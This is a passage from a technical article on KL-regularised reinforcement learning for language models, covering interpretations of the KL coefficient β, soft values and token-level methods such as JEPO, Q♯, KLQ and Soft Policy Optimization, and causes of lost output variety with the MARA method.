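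The coefficient β is harder to justify. Korbak and colleagues correctly remark that any β other than 1 can be absorbed into the reward, but dividing a log-probability by β raises the probability to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a single verdict counts as ten independent verdicts that all agree. In the example of the inoffensive replies, this raises B's probability from 0.466 to 0.994 and cuts A's to 0.006, although A has an even chance of being inoffensive. In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues describe β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning", and in the Bayesian paper they concede that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

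Reward models trained on comparisons allow a more concrete reading. Ziegler and colleagues fitted r so that the chance of a labeller picking an option was proportional to exp(r). If this rule held for any number of options, and a labeller picked one answer from a huge number sampled from the starting model, the pick would follow π* with β = 1. But the team then rescaled the rewards to have a variance of 1, which changes the ratios between the exponentials. Using any other value of β also changes these ratios.

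With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, the update resembles conditioning on the answer passing an unreliable checker. The checker passes every correct answer and passes a wrong one with probability exp(−1/β), which is 37% at β = 1 and about two in a billion at β = 0.05. For small β, the target is therefore almost the same as the starting model conditioned on being correct, and it is reasonable to call the update Bayesian.

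The word "inference" can also suggest that an algorithm derived this way learns well. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, show that the popular way of treating reinforcement learning as inference can perform poorly even on very basic problems. An agent that doesn't know the rewards has to consider what each action would teach it, as well as what it earns. They also show that a small modification yields algorithms that provably perform well. Their criticism applies to any claim that an algorithm explores efficiently because it has a Bayesian derivation, but not to the identity between J and V, which takes the reward as given. A language model in training learns rewards only for the answers it samples, so it can miss good answers that it rarely writes.

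### Closeness as an end or a means

Even with a literal likelihood, the Bayesian argument needs π0 to be a prior worth having. Readers who discussed the argument online disagreed about whether it is. One objected that the best action is not random, so a model should usually give the output that looks best. If a developer wants ten different answers, the reward should fall as an answer becomes more similar to earlier ones. On this view, staying close to web text is useful only as a stopgap, to keep the model exploring and to stop it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up. Another reader said that a spread of probabilities is the right answer when predicting the weather but not when finding the shortest path through a maze.

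The authors replied that web text already contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values. If that text is roughly what people want, fine-tuning only has to make adjustments, and the reward model only has to be accurate for similar text. They added that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly. Another participant sided with them because human feedback may never be good enough to judge whether a model's complex claims are true, in which case staying near existing data limits the damage.

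Most of this defence also values closeness to π0 as a means, because the reward model is imperfect, which the objector had accepted too. The disagreement is about what the model is for. The authors eventually called it mostly philosophical, since closeness may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker but might matter in itself for a knowledge base that people consult. The mathematics cannot settle this, because it takes π0 as given.

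### Where the reward really is a log-probability

In one setting the Bayesian reading needs no invented variable. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, wanted to train models on problems such as mathematical proofs, where a dataset supplies a reference answer but no simple program can check a new one. The model writes a chain of thought c, meaning its reasoning, and then an answer. They treat the chain as a hidden variable and try to raise the probability of the reference answer a*. That probability is an average over chains, so Jensen's inequality gives a bound:

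log π(a* | x) ≥ average over c from π of log π(a* | x, c)

Suppose the model writes a helpful chain 20% of the time and an unhelpful one otherwise. It gives the reference answer a* with probability 0.9 after a helpful chain and 0.1 after an unhelpful one. The overall probability of a* is then 0.26, whose log is −1.347. The average of the log probabilities over chains is −1.863.

The KL penalty enters when the chains come from the starting model while the model in training still supplies the answers. Tang and colleagues prove that

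log( average over c from π0 of π(a* | x, c) ) ≥ average over c from π of log π(a* | x, c) − KL(π || π0)

where the divergence covers only the chains. This is V ≥ J(π) with log π(a* | x, c) as the reward and β = 1. If the starting model has the 20–80 split above, the best policy writes the helpful chain 69% of the time and reaches −1.347 exactly. Here the soft value is the log-likelihood of a real answer in a dataset, which is a sensible thing to want. Unlike an ordinary reward, this one changes as the model learns to give a* after a chain, so training can raise the soft value as well as close the gap.

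Their experiments, however, used β = 0.001 and applied the penalty to the whole output. With a coefficient this small, the objective is no longer a lower bound on the likelihood under π0's chains. In the example, a model that always writes the helpful chain scores −0.107, above −1.347. The objective is still below the likelihood under the trained model's own chains, but that follows from the simpler inequality, which still holds after subtracting any penalty. Tang and colleagues give practical reasons for their penalty, saying that it prevented the output format from collapsing and stopped noisy updates from moving the model too far.

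The method, called JEPO, also has a tighter version, which averages the probabilities of a* over several chains before taking the log. Both versions reward chains that make a* more likely and include a supervised term that trains the model to give a* after each chain. Tang and colleagues tested them on Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, sampling four chains per prompt in the main comparisons.

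The first experiment used MATH, a set of problems with short answers, with 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. The baseline was reinforcement learning with a reward from Sympy, a program that can check whether two expressions are equal. The baseline did best on the training problems, but multi-sample JEPO matched it on the test problems. With the larger model, JEPO reached about 70% test accuracy, modestly above the baseline. Using more chains per update (one, two, four and eight were tested) gave more reward for the same divergence from the starting model, as one would expect from a tighter bound.

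The next dataset, drawn from Numina, had about 22,000 problems, at least 40% of which had answers that Sympy could not verify. Measured by Sympy alone, the baseline improved slightly faster than JEPO. Tang and colleagues then used a language model to judge the answers that Sympy had rejected, taking a majority of five votes. On this combined measure, JEPO improved faster and ended slightly higher, especially on the problems that Sympy could not verify. Training with both methods together did about as well as the better of the two on each measure.

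The third dataset had 58,088 items with proofs as answers and no verifiable reward. After the same number of passes through the data, JEPO assigned the test set's reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did, at both model sizes. Without its supervised term, JEPO levelled off at a worse result. This evidence is weaker than the accuracy figures because nobody judged proofs written by the trained models, and a model can assign a higher likelihood to a reference proof without being able to write a correct proof. JEPO also generates chains on every pass, so it uses more compute than supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes.

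These results support training on a Jensen bound when no checker exists, but they do not test the penalty at the coefficient the theorem requires. Tang and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on MATH and found that larger values gave more reward per unit of divergence but less improvement in a fixed number of steps.

### A limit on the divergence

The same objective follows from an assumption that involves no evidence at all. Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward from a policy whose divergence from π0 is at most ε nats. The standard method is to attach a price to the constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

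average reward under π − β × ( KL(π || π0) − ε )

This is J(π) + βε. The last term is the same for every policy, so the maximum is again at π*. The remaining step is to find the β at which π* has a divergence of exactly ε. In the three-answer example:

| Limit on the divergence (nats) | β that meets it | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 0.440 |
| 0.252 | 1 | 0.811 |
| 2.535 | 0.25 | 1.908 |

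With a limit ε of 2.996 nats or more, the policy that always gives C is allowed, so the limit no longer matters and β is zero. Below that, β is the extra reward per nat that the best policy would gain if the developer relaxed the limit slightly. The soft value is that policy's average reward minus βε.

Fan's derivation of the target policy also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but that multiplier makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is fixed beforehand. Treating β as a multiplier explains where the coefficient comes from, but still assumes that the KL is the right measure of distance. Limiting a different divergence would lead to a different policy. The developer must also have some reason for the limit, such as a belief that the reward model is reliable only near the text it was trained on.

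### An adversary who alters the reward

Brekelmans and colleagues start instead from uncertainty about the reward. They imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then lowers the reward of each answer by an amount Δ(y), which may be negative. The adversary has a budget set by π0. In the notation used here (their β is the inverse), it is

average under π0 of exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

For a given policy, the lowest average reward that the adversary can force is exactly J(π). This follows from the second Donsker–Varadhan formula with g = Δ/β, which gives

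average of Δ under π ≤ β KL(π || π0) + β log( average under π0 of exp(Δ/β) )

The last term is at most zero for any error within the budget, so the adversary can remove at most β KL(π || π0). Choosing Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)) removes exactly that much and uses the whole budget. The policy's true average reward is therefore at least the KL-regularised objective J(π) whenever the true reward differs from r by an error within the budget. The soft value is the highest such guarantee for any policy, and π* is the policy that attains it.

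In the three-answer example with β = 1, the adversary's best reply to π* is as follows:

| Answer | Reward r | Reduction Δ | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.559 | 0.559 |
| B | 1 | 0.441 | 0.559 |
| C | 2 | 1.441 | 0.559 |

Every answer now yields the soft value, so favouring one over another brings no gain. Game theorists call this indifference, which is typical of an equilibrium between two players. Economists call the common value a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff worth as much as a gamble.

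Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent in a small grid world that earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. A strongly regularised policy withstands large reductions in reward but achieves a lower objective value, while a weakly regularised one is almost deterministic and withstands only small reductions. They computed these reductions from the trained policies, so the experiment doesn't show how a learned reward model goes wrong.

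This derivation gives the most direct reason to penalise divergence when the reward is unreliable. The adversary can lower the reward of a single answer by up to β log(1/π0(y)), provided it raises the rewards of the others enough. At β = 1, this limit is 0.357 for the common answer A, 2.996 for the rare answer C, and 13.8 for an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts. A reward model trained on comparisons of the starting model's answers may well make larger errors on rarer text.

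But the budget comes from the choice of penalty, not from any measurement of the reward model's errors. It covers overestimates only if underestimates elsewhere balance them. If the reward model overrates some answers and underrates none, the average of exp(Δ/β) is above 1, so the error is outside the budget for every β. When an error is outside the budget, the guarantee falls by β times the log of that average. For example, suppose r overrates A by 0.4 and is right about B and C. With β = 1, the average is 1.344, and the guarantee for π* drops from 0.559 to 0.263.

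The guarantee also depends on constants that don't affect training, such as the β log N that separates an entropy bonus from a KL penalty with a uniform π0. Brekelmans and colleagues found that earlier work had used the entropy version to plot sets of tolerable errors. Those plots suggested that stronger regularisation could make a policy less robust, but measuring divergence from a normalised π0 reverses that conclusion.

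The three justifications lead to the same policy but make different assumptions:

| Starting point | What it assumes | Meaning of β |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian update | exp(r/β) measures how strongly an answer is supported by evidence | Each verdict counts 1/β times |
| Limit on divergence | The developer wants a limit and measures it by the KL | Reward gained per extra nat allowed |
| Adversary | Errors in the reward fit a budget set by π0 | Scale of the errors |

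They also lead to different ways of choosing the coefficient β, and the resulting values need not agree. If the reward really is a log-probability, β should be 1. If the developer wants to limit the KL divergence, β should be whatever value meets that limit. If the developer is worried about errors in the reward, β should be large enough for the budget to cover them.

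## Splitting the bound over tokens and environment steps

So far, a complete answer has counted as one action with one reward. But the model samples hundreds of tokens to produce that answer, and training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. The reward usually arrives only at the end, so it provides little information about which probabilities to change, but the KL penalty splits exactly into one term for each token.

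### The chain rule and the per-token penalty

Write s for a partial answer (the prompt and everything written so far) and a for the next token. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log( π(y | x) / π0(y | x) ) = sum over tokens of log( π(a | s) / π0(a | s) )

Averaging both sides under π gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π || π0) = average under π of the sum, over the partial answers s it passes through, of KL( π(· | s) || π0(· | s) )

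The dot stands for all possible next tokens. The KL penalty weights each partial answer by the probability that π produces it, so even a large change in the model's behaviour after a partial answer it never produces adds nothing to the penalty.

The three-answer example becomes a small tree if B and C share a first token. The first token is then either A or "the rest", with probabilities 0.70 and 0.30 under π0. After "the rest", π0 gives B a probability of 5/6 and C a probability of 1/6. The target policy for β = 1 has a divergence of 0.252 nats from π0. The first token contributes 0.192 nats. The second has a divergence of 0.100 nats, but the target reaches it only 60% of the time, so it contributes 0.060.

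In training, each token the model writes therefore incurs a penalty of β log(π/π0), and the last token also receives the reward. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that this token-level problem is the same as the whole-answer problem only if there is no discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Dividing the summed log-ratio by the answer's length also changes the objective. In tasks with tools, the sum should include only the tokens the model wrote.

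A token's update should account for everything the token can still affect. In the gradient Levine derives, the token's weight is the reward minus the penalties from that token onward. At the target policy, the first token's weight is 0.559 for every answer. No answer is favored over another, as in the adversary example, so the expected update is zero.

### The soft value of a partial answer

The bound also holds from any point within an answer. Let V(s) be the highest penalised reward that any policy can expect from s onwards. For a complete answer, V(s) is the reward. For a partial one, work backwards from the end:

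V(s) = β log( average over a from π0 of exp( V(s, a)/β ) )

This is the soft Bellman recursion, named after the equation that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to work out values backwards. The best next-token probabilities have the same form as the target for whole answers:

π*(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp( (V(s, a) − V(s))/β )

In the tree, the soft value after "the rest" is log( (5/6)e + (1/6)e² ) = 1.252. One step earlier, the soft value is log( 0.70 × e⁰ + 0.30 × e^1.252 ) = 0.559, as found before. The target gives "the rest" a probability of 0.30 × exp(1.252 − 0.559) = 0.600, which equals the sum of its probabilities for B and C.

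Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the exponentials and logarithms at successive steps cancel. What remains is a single average over complete answers:

V(s) = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the ways π0 would finish s )

This makes soft values much easier to learn. A developer can let the reference model finish a partial answer many times and record the rewards, without first knowing the values of later tokens or the best policy.

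### Optimising each token on its own

A simpler method is to score a token by the average reward that π0 would earn after it, often called the reward-to-go. After "the rest", that average is 1.167. Using it in place of 1.252 gives "the rest" a probability of 0.579 instead of 0.600.

The smaller figure is correct for a model that will keep following π0 after the first token. The same figure appeared earlier as the best choice for a network that had to keep B five times as common as C. But a model that can also change its second token will choose C more often, which makes what follows the first token more valuable. The soft value includes this later improvement, minus its KL penalty.

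| Answer | Starting model π0 | Steered by soft value (π*) | Steered by average reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.421 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.211 | 0.204 |

A natural-looking training method also produces the last column. At every partial answer, it maximises the average advantage minus β times the next-token divergence, where a token's advantage is the change it makes to the average reward-to-go under π0. Zhang shows that the resulting token probabilities multiply to the whole-answer target only if the logs of the local normalisers, which make each set of probabilities add up to one, have the same total along every answer. In the tree, these totals are 0.159 for A but 0.244 for B and C. The difference of 0.085 equals 1.252 − 1.167, the improvement that the average leaves out.

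The loss here is less than 0.001 in the objective, but it can be much larger when β is small and good answers are rare. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches. The left branch always earns 0.1. On the right, the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.05. As β approaches zero, a policy that steers by the average always goes left and earns 0.1, while the best policy goes right and earns 1. At β = 0.1, the soft value of the right branch is already 0.70.

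Zhou and colleagues also claim that steering by the average moves further from the reference model if π0 rarely goes left, but their proof counts only the divergence at the first choice. By the chain rule, always picking the rare reward on the right adds another log 20, or 3.0 nats. Their conclusion holds only if π0 goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right.

The average can still be the more practical score. Zhang proves that the gradient for the token-by-token target needs only the final reward of one answer per prompt, with no network to estimate values. Fitting the soft target token by token, however, requires a soft value at every partial answer. His paper leaves large-scale experiments to future work, so it doesn't show how much reward is lost by using the easier target.

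Repeating the token-by-token step can also remove the error if the reference stays fixed and the new values include later penalties. In the tree, the first round already makes the second token optimal. Recomputing the value of "the rest" under the new policy gives 1.252, and a second round brings the first token to 0.600.

### Guiding a frozen model with soft values

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, uses soft values to steer a model without changing its parameters. It trains a small separate network to predict the distribution of the final reward the reference model would get after each possible next token. It then multiplies each token's probability by the predicted average of exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The predicted distribution doesn't depend on β, so the same network works for every value.

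Guidance leads the model to partial answers that it would seldom write alone, so the training data must include them. Q♯ starts each answer with the guided policy, switches to the reference model at a random point and records the reward. It adds these results to the dataset, retrains the network and repeats. Two rounds were enough in the experiments.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the network only has to predict p, the chance that the reference model will finish correctly. The multiplier is then 1 − p + p × exp(1/β). The main baseline, controlled decoding (CD), uses exp(p/β) instead. Both rank tokens in the same order, but they can differ greatly in strength. At β = 0.1, the value in most of the experiments, consider how far each method favours one token over another:

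| Chance of success after each token | Change in odds with CD | Change in odds with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.5 | 55 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.01 against 0.0001 | 1.1 times | 69 times |

CD changes token probabilities a lot when the model is likely to succeed anyway, but barely changes them when one token makes a rare success a hundred times more likely. This probably explains much of the difference in divergence that Zhou and colleagues measured. They used a 1-billion-parameter network to guide Meta's 8-billion-parameter models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and on 500 problems from the harder MATH dataset.

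| Model and test | Accuracy alone | With CD | With Q♯ | KL with CD | KL with Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ improved accuracy over CD by at most 2.2 percentage points, but its divergence was less than half of CD's in every case. As β fell, CD's divergence grew so quickly that its accuracy on GSM8K dropped below that of the unguided model. Some of the improvement may have other causes, since CD as originally proposed also learns from a fixed dataset with a squared-error loss. In a test on held-out training problems, replacing Q♯'s loss with squared error lowered its accuracy by one or two points.

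The same small network could also guide the much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, raising its accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. Using a 3-billion-parameter network instead raised accuracy to 64.1%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a path-finding puzzle in which a model learns a bad shortcut from ordinary pre-training. It picks the first step at random and then follows that path to its end. Q♯ almost completely fixed this, while the methods that trained the model directly did no better than the shortcut. CD did about as well as Q♯, so this result supports guiding a model with a learned value in general, but not using soft values in particular.

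### Building the values into the policy

Rearranging the formula for the best next token shows that a policy already contains most of a value function. Let Q(s, a) be the value of writing a after s, before subtracting the penalty for a itself. At the optimum,

Q(s, a) = β log( π(a | s) / π0(a | s) ) + V(s)

Brown and colleagues base their method, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), on this equation. The policy π is the language model, and an extra output on the same network estimates V(s). Training fits Q to value estimates that combine the final reward with the network's own predictions at later tokens. Because Q includes the policy's log-probabilities, fitting Q changes the policy too. The equation also lets KLQ start from a pre-trained model, which value-based methods otherwise have no obvious way to use. The policy starts as a copy of π0, so every log-ratio is zero and Q equals V.

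They compared KLQ with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and limits the size of each update. With models of about a billion parameters, the two algorithms reached similar rewards at similar divergences, both on summaries of Reddit posts and on single replies in a dialogue. They also proved that KLQ produces the same sequence of policies as a modified PPO if each round of fitting is exact, which makes the similar results less surprising.

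GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred KLQ's outputs at every coefficient tested. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's more principled treatment of the penalty may be the reason. But they used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the estimates are imprecise.

Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, remove the value output as well. They estimate the soft value of the prompt once, before training, and then add up the log-ratios:

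V(s) = V(x) + β × (sum of the log-ratios of the tokens so far)

For answer C under the target policy, the prompt's value is 0.559. The first token adds 0.693, giving 1.252, and the second adds 0.748, giving 2.000, which is C's reward. For an untrained policy, the sum stays at 0.559, which is 1.441 below the reward. Training only has to correct this final mismatch. Cohen and colleagues prove that the intermediate values satisfy the soft Bellman recursion for any policy, because next-token probabilities add up to one. If the final values match the rewards for every possible answer, the intermediate values are all correct and the policy is π*.

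The equation holds for every answer, whoever wrote it, so the method can learn from earlier training runs or human solutions, while PPO needs answers from the current policy. On two sets of competitive programming problems, CodeContests and TACO, Soft Policy Optimization beat PPO at solving a problem at least once in ten attempts. Training was also about 85% faster, because the machines that generate answers needed new copies of the model less often.

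### When the environment is random

In a task with tools, a web search may return different pages each time, and a simulated user may give different replies. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the model's token probabilities and the environment's output probabilities. The environment's factors are the same under π and π0, so they cancel in the log-ratio, and the penalty still covers only the model's tokens.

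They do not cancel in the target. Multiplying each trajectory's probability by exp(r/β) favours trajectories in which the model chose well, but also those in which it just got lucky. Suppose β = 1 and the model chooses between a certain reward of 1.1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The starting model picks each option half the time.

| Trajectory | Reward | Probability under π0 | Trajectory target | Best attainable policy |
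|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure reward | 1.1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.525 |
| Gamble, lost | 0 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.238 |
| Gamble, won | 2 | 0.250 | 0.513 | 0.238 |

The trajectory soft value is log( 0.5e^1.1 + 0.25e⁰ + 0.25e² ) = 1.281. The objective could reach this value only if the gamble paid off 88% of the time, and the model can't control how often it pays off. Since the gamble is worth 1 on average, the best attainable objective is log( 0.5e^1.1 + 0.5e¹ ) = 1.051.

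The inequality V ≥ J(π) still holds, but no policy can reach equality, because the quantity inside Jensen's average varies with the outcome of the gamble whatever the model does. By the gap identity, the remaining gap of 0.23 is the divergence of the best attainable behaviour from the trajectory target. By the chain rule, about 0.21 of this divergence comes from the fair odds of the gamble and 0.02 from the model's choice.

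Zhang gives an even simpler case, with one forced action and a random reward of 0 or 1. Every policy scores 0.5, but the trajectory soft value at β = 1 is 0.620. Training cannot close this gap, though a developer might mistake it for room for improvement.

Taking the model's choices from the trajectory target is worse. The target assigns the gamble a probability of 58%, although the sure reward is higher than the gamble's average. A policy that gambled this often would have an objective of 1.028, lower than the untrained model's 1.050. With β = 0.1, the target's probability of gambling is 99.98%, compared with 27% for the best attainable policy. Levine traces this risk-seeking to a hidden assumption that the agent can change the environment's odds as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty.

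His solution is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the policy vary. The recursion then treats the two kinds of step differently. At the model's own tokens, it takes β times the log of the average exponential, as before. At the environment's outputs, it takes the ordinary average:

V(before the output) = average over outputs of V(after the output)

In the example, this gives the gamble a value of 1 instead of log( (1 + e²)/2 ) = 1.434, and the starting point a value of 1.051. The corrected value is an upper bound on J, and a policy can reach it. Levine derives the same solution from Jensen's inequality by requiring the approximating distribution to share the environment's true probabilities.

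Training that maximises J on real trajectories needs no correction, because those trajectories already reflect the environment's probabilities. Methods that estimate soft values by exponentiating the rewards of whole trajectories can go wrong when the environment is random. Q♯ and Soft Policy Optimization both assume that it is not. Zhang's token-by-token target is safer here because it uses ordinary averages of reward. He proves that random tool outputs add noise but no bias to its gradient. He also sketches, but does not test, a way to learn the corrected soft values by training a network to predict the average soft value after the next output.

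A program's output is not random in this sense if the same call always returns the same text, so the simpler formula still applies even when the model could not have predicted that text. Randomness can also come from a judge that gives the same answer different scores on different occasions, even when no tools are used. Exponentiating single scores then rewards lucky grading, so the scores for each answer should be averaged first.

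## Choosing the coefficient and predicting the result

The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence. Its value means little without the scale of the reward, because multiplying both β and every reward by ten leaves the target policy unchanged. Developers often choose β by trial and error, but the formula for the target policy lets them work out much of the result beforehand.

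### The log-odds formula

Dividing the target probability of one answer by that of another cancels the normaliser exp(V/β). Taking logs gives

log( π*(y1)/π*(y2) ) = log( π0(y1)/π0(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) )/β

The formula uses only the two rewards and the two probabilities under the starting model, so it doesn't require estimating V. It is the logarithm of the odds calculation for C against A in the three-answer example.

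GX-Chen and colleagues work out what this formula implies when β is small. If two answers are equally likely under π0, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely under the target. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so with such a small β the target puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring answers, unless π0 makes them less likely than the others by a similarly huge factor.

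If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their relative odds are the same as under π0, whatever the value of β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a correct but unusual solution more likely relative to a correct and common one.

When a rarer answer earns more, one value of β makes the two equally likely:

β = (difference in reward) / (difference in log-probability under π0)

GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a better one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the switch from the first to the second at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In training, the favoured output did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the three-answer example, the favoured answer changes twice as β falls, from A to B at 0.97 and from B to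 C at 0.62.

A policy trained at one β can also be used to estimate the results of other values. If we multiply each answer's change in log-probability from π0 to π* by λ, add it to the log-probability under π0 and rescale, we get the target for β/λ. With λ = 4, the three-answer target of 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211 becomes 0.004, 0.084 and 0.912, the target found earlier for β = 0.25. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this method token by token to adjust β for each training example without training extra models. For tokens, the method is only approximate because the normalisers differ between partial answers.

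### Rewards of 0 or 1

With a verifiable reward, the only thing that matters about the starting model is p, the probability that it answers correctly. The quantity exp(r/β) equals exp(1/β) with probability p and 1 otherwise, so

V = β log( 1 − p + p exp(1/β) )

The target's success rate is p exp(1/β) divided by the expression inside the logarithm.

| β | V, p = 0.1 | Target success rate, p = 0.1 | KL from π0 (nats), p = 0.1 | Target success rate, p = 0.001 |
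|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 23.2% | 0.073 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.247 | 45.1% | 0.408 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.551 | 94.3% | 1.958 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 99.96% | 2.298 | 95.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.885 | almost 100% | 2.303 | almost 100% |

The divergence levels off at −log p, here 2.303 nats. The starting model with its wrong answers removed has this divergence and always succeeds, so perfect success never requires more. For a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the limit is 6.9 nats. Developers can average −log p over their training problems, leaving out any the model never solves, and compare the result with the measured divergence. If the measured divergence is much larger, training has also changed things the reward didn't require, such as wording or length.

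Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target success rate μ instead of β, since it is easier to interpret. Solving for β gives

β = 1 / [ log( μ/(1 − μ) ) − log( p/(1 − p) ) ]

To reach a 90% success rate from a starting rate of 50%, β should be 0.46. From 10% it should be 0.23, and from 1% it should be 0.15. Using a single β for a whole dataset therefore sets different target success rates for easy and hard problems.

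The differences disappear when β is very small. At β = 0.01, the target is already almost always correct on any problem the model has a realistic chance of solving. Lowering β to 0.001 hardly changes the target, so if runs at these two values turn out differently, the cause is the training process.

Some algorithms change the effective value of β. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that with 0/1 rewards this increases the difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the current policy's success rate. This is equivalent to halving β when p is 50% and dividing it by about ten when p is 1%. If each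 round of training finds its optimum exactly, a model that starts at 10% with β = 1 settles at about 45%, compared with 23% in the table.

### Why trained models lose variety

Researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Dymetman cites several studies in which training with verifiable rewards improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the starting model's. The target policy cannot be the cause of this drop, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, which is greater than 1. Its pass@k is therefore at least as high as the starting model's for every k.

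Dymetman's explanation is that a real network can't represent the target exactly, so training produces some other policy. When β is small, the objective ranks the available policies almost entirely by success rate. He gives an example with five answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and divides its probability among the correct answers much as π0 does. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the probability. The second policy has the higher J when β is below about 0.064.

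*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) likewise blames the divergence used to fit a restricted model, and defends the target itself. Its target is the starting model with wrong answers removed, and it trains towards this using a family of divergences. Divergences near KL(π || target) produce models that match or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on accuracy. Those towards the other end of the family preserve much more variety, but training with them is unstable without clipping. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also partly blames the usual KL penalty, and replaces it with other divergences.

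GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the target, but they define collapse more strictly. They count a policy as collapsed if it gives any high-reward answer a low probability, even if that answer was already rare under π0. Their argument explains why rare answers stay rare, and the limits of the network can explain why common ones disappear.

The target alone does not seem to explain one of their own experiments. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either number equally, so under the target the odds between 1 and 2 would not have changed. But across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred.

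*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes that the collapse arises from the training process. In its simplified model, each outcome's update is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally good outcomes gains probability faster. The paper calls full collapse inevitable, but its equation implies that if all the best outcomes earn the same reward, the drift stops once the policy produces only those outcomes, because their advantages are then zero.

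### Changing the reward to change the target

GX-Chen and colleagues use the log-odds formula to design a more varied target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first picks a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it chooses the one most probable under π0 as the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log( π0(z)/π0(y) )

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The extra term offsets a good answer's lower starting probability, so all good answers are equally likely under the target distribution. For example, if β = 0.1 and a correct answer is a quarter as likely as the anchor, its reward rises from 1 to 1.139.

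In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce the two numbers about equally often, and MARA matched ordinary training on correctness. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model. They tested it on creative questions, scoring the answers with a different reward model and counting how many of ten were meaningfully distinct. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm that they had built MARA on.

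| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.166 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 4.62 |

The standard errors on the last column are about 0.25, so only the version with reversed KL shows a clear gain in distinct answers. A measure based on differences in meaning shows no improvement over the baselines.

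The third test was drug design, where a model had 10,000 attempts to find molecules that score well on binding, ease of synthesis and other properties. Replacing the reward in REINVENT, a leading method, with MARA raised the average number of high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on the other. At a stricter threshold, the counts rose from 1,614 to 1,796 and from 1,098 to 1,235. These gains depended on the weight of the reward. With that weight doubled, REINVENT alone did slightly better than MARA at the stricter threshold on both tasks.

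MARA clearly helps when there are a few distinct answers. For long texts, giving every good string equal probability is a questionable goal, because most strings that pass the threshold may be odd phrasings that π0 would almost never generate. The problem is smaller in practice because MARA can only adjust answers that the policy has already sampled.

### Penalising the divergence in the other direction

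Since KL(π0 || π) becomes infinite if π drops any answer that π0 gives, it looks like a natural way to protect variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under this penalty:

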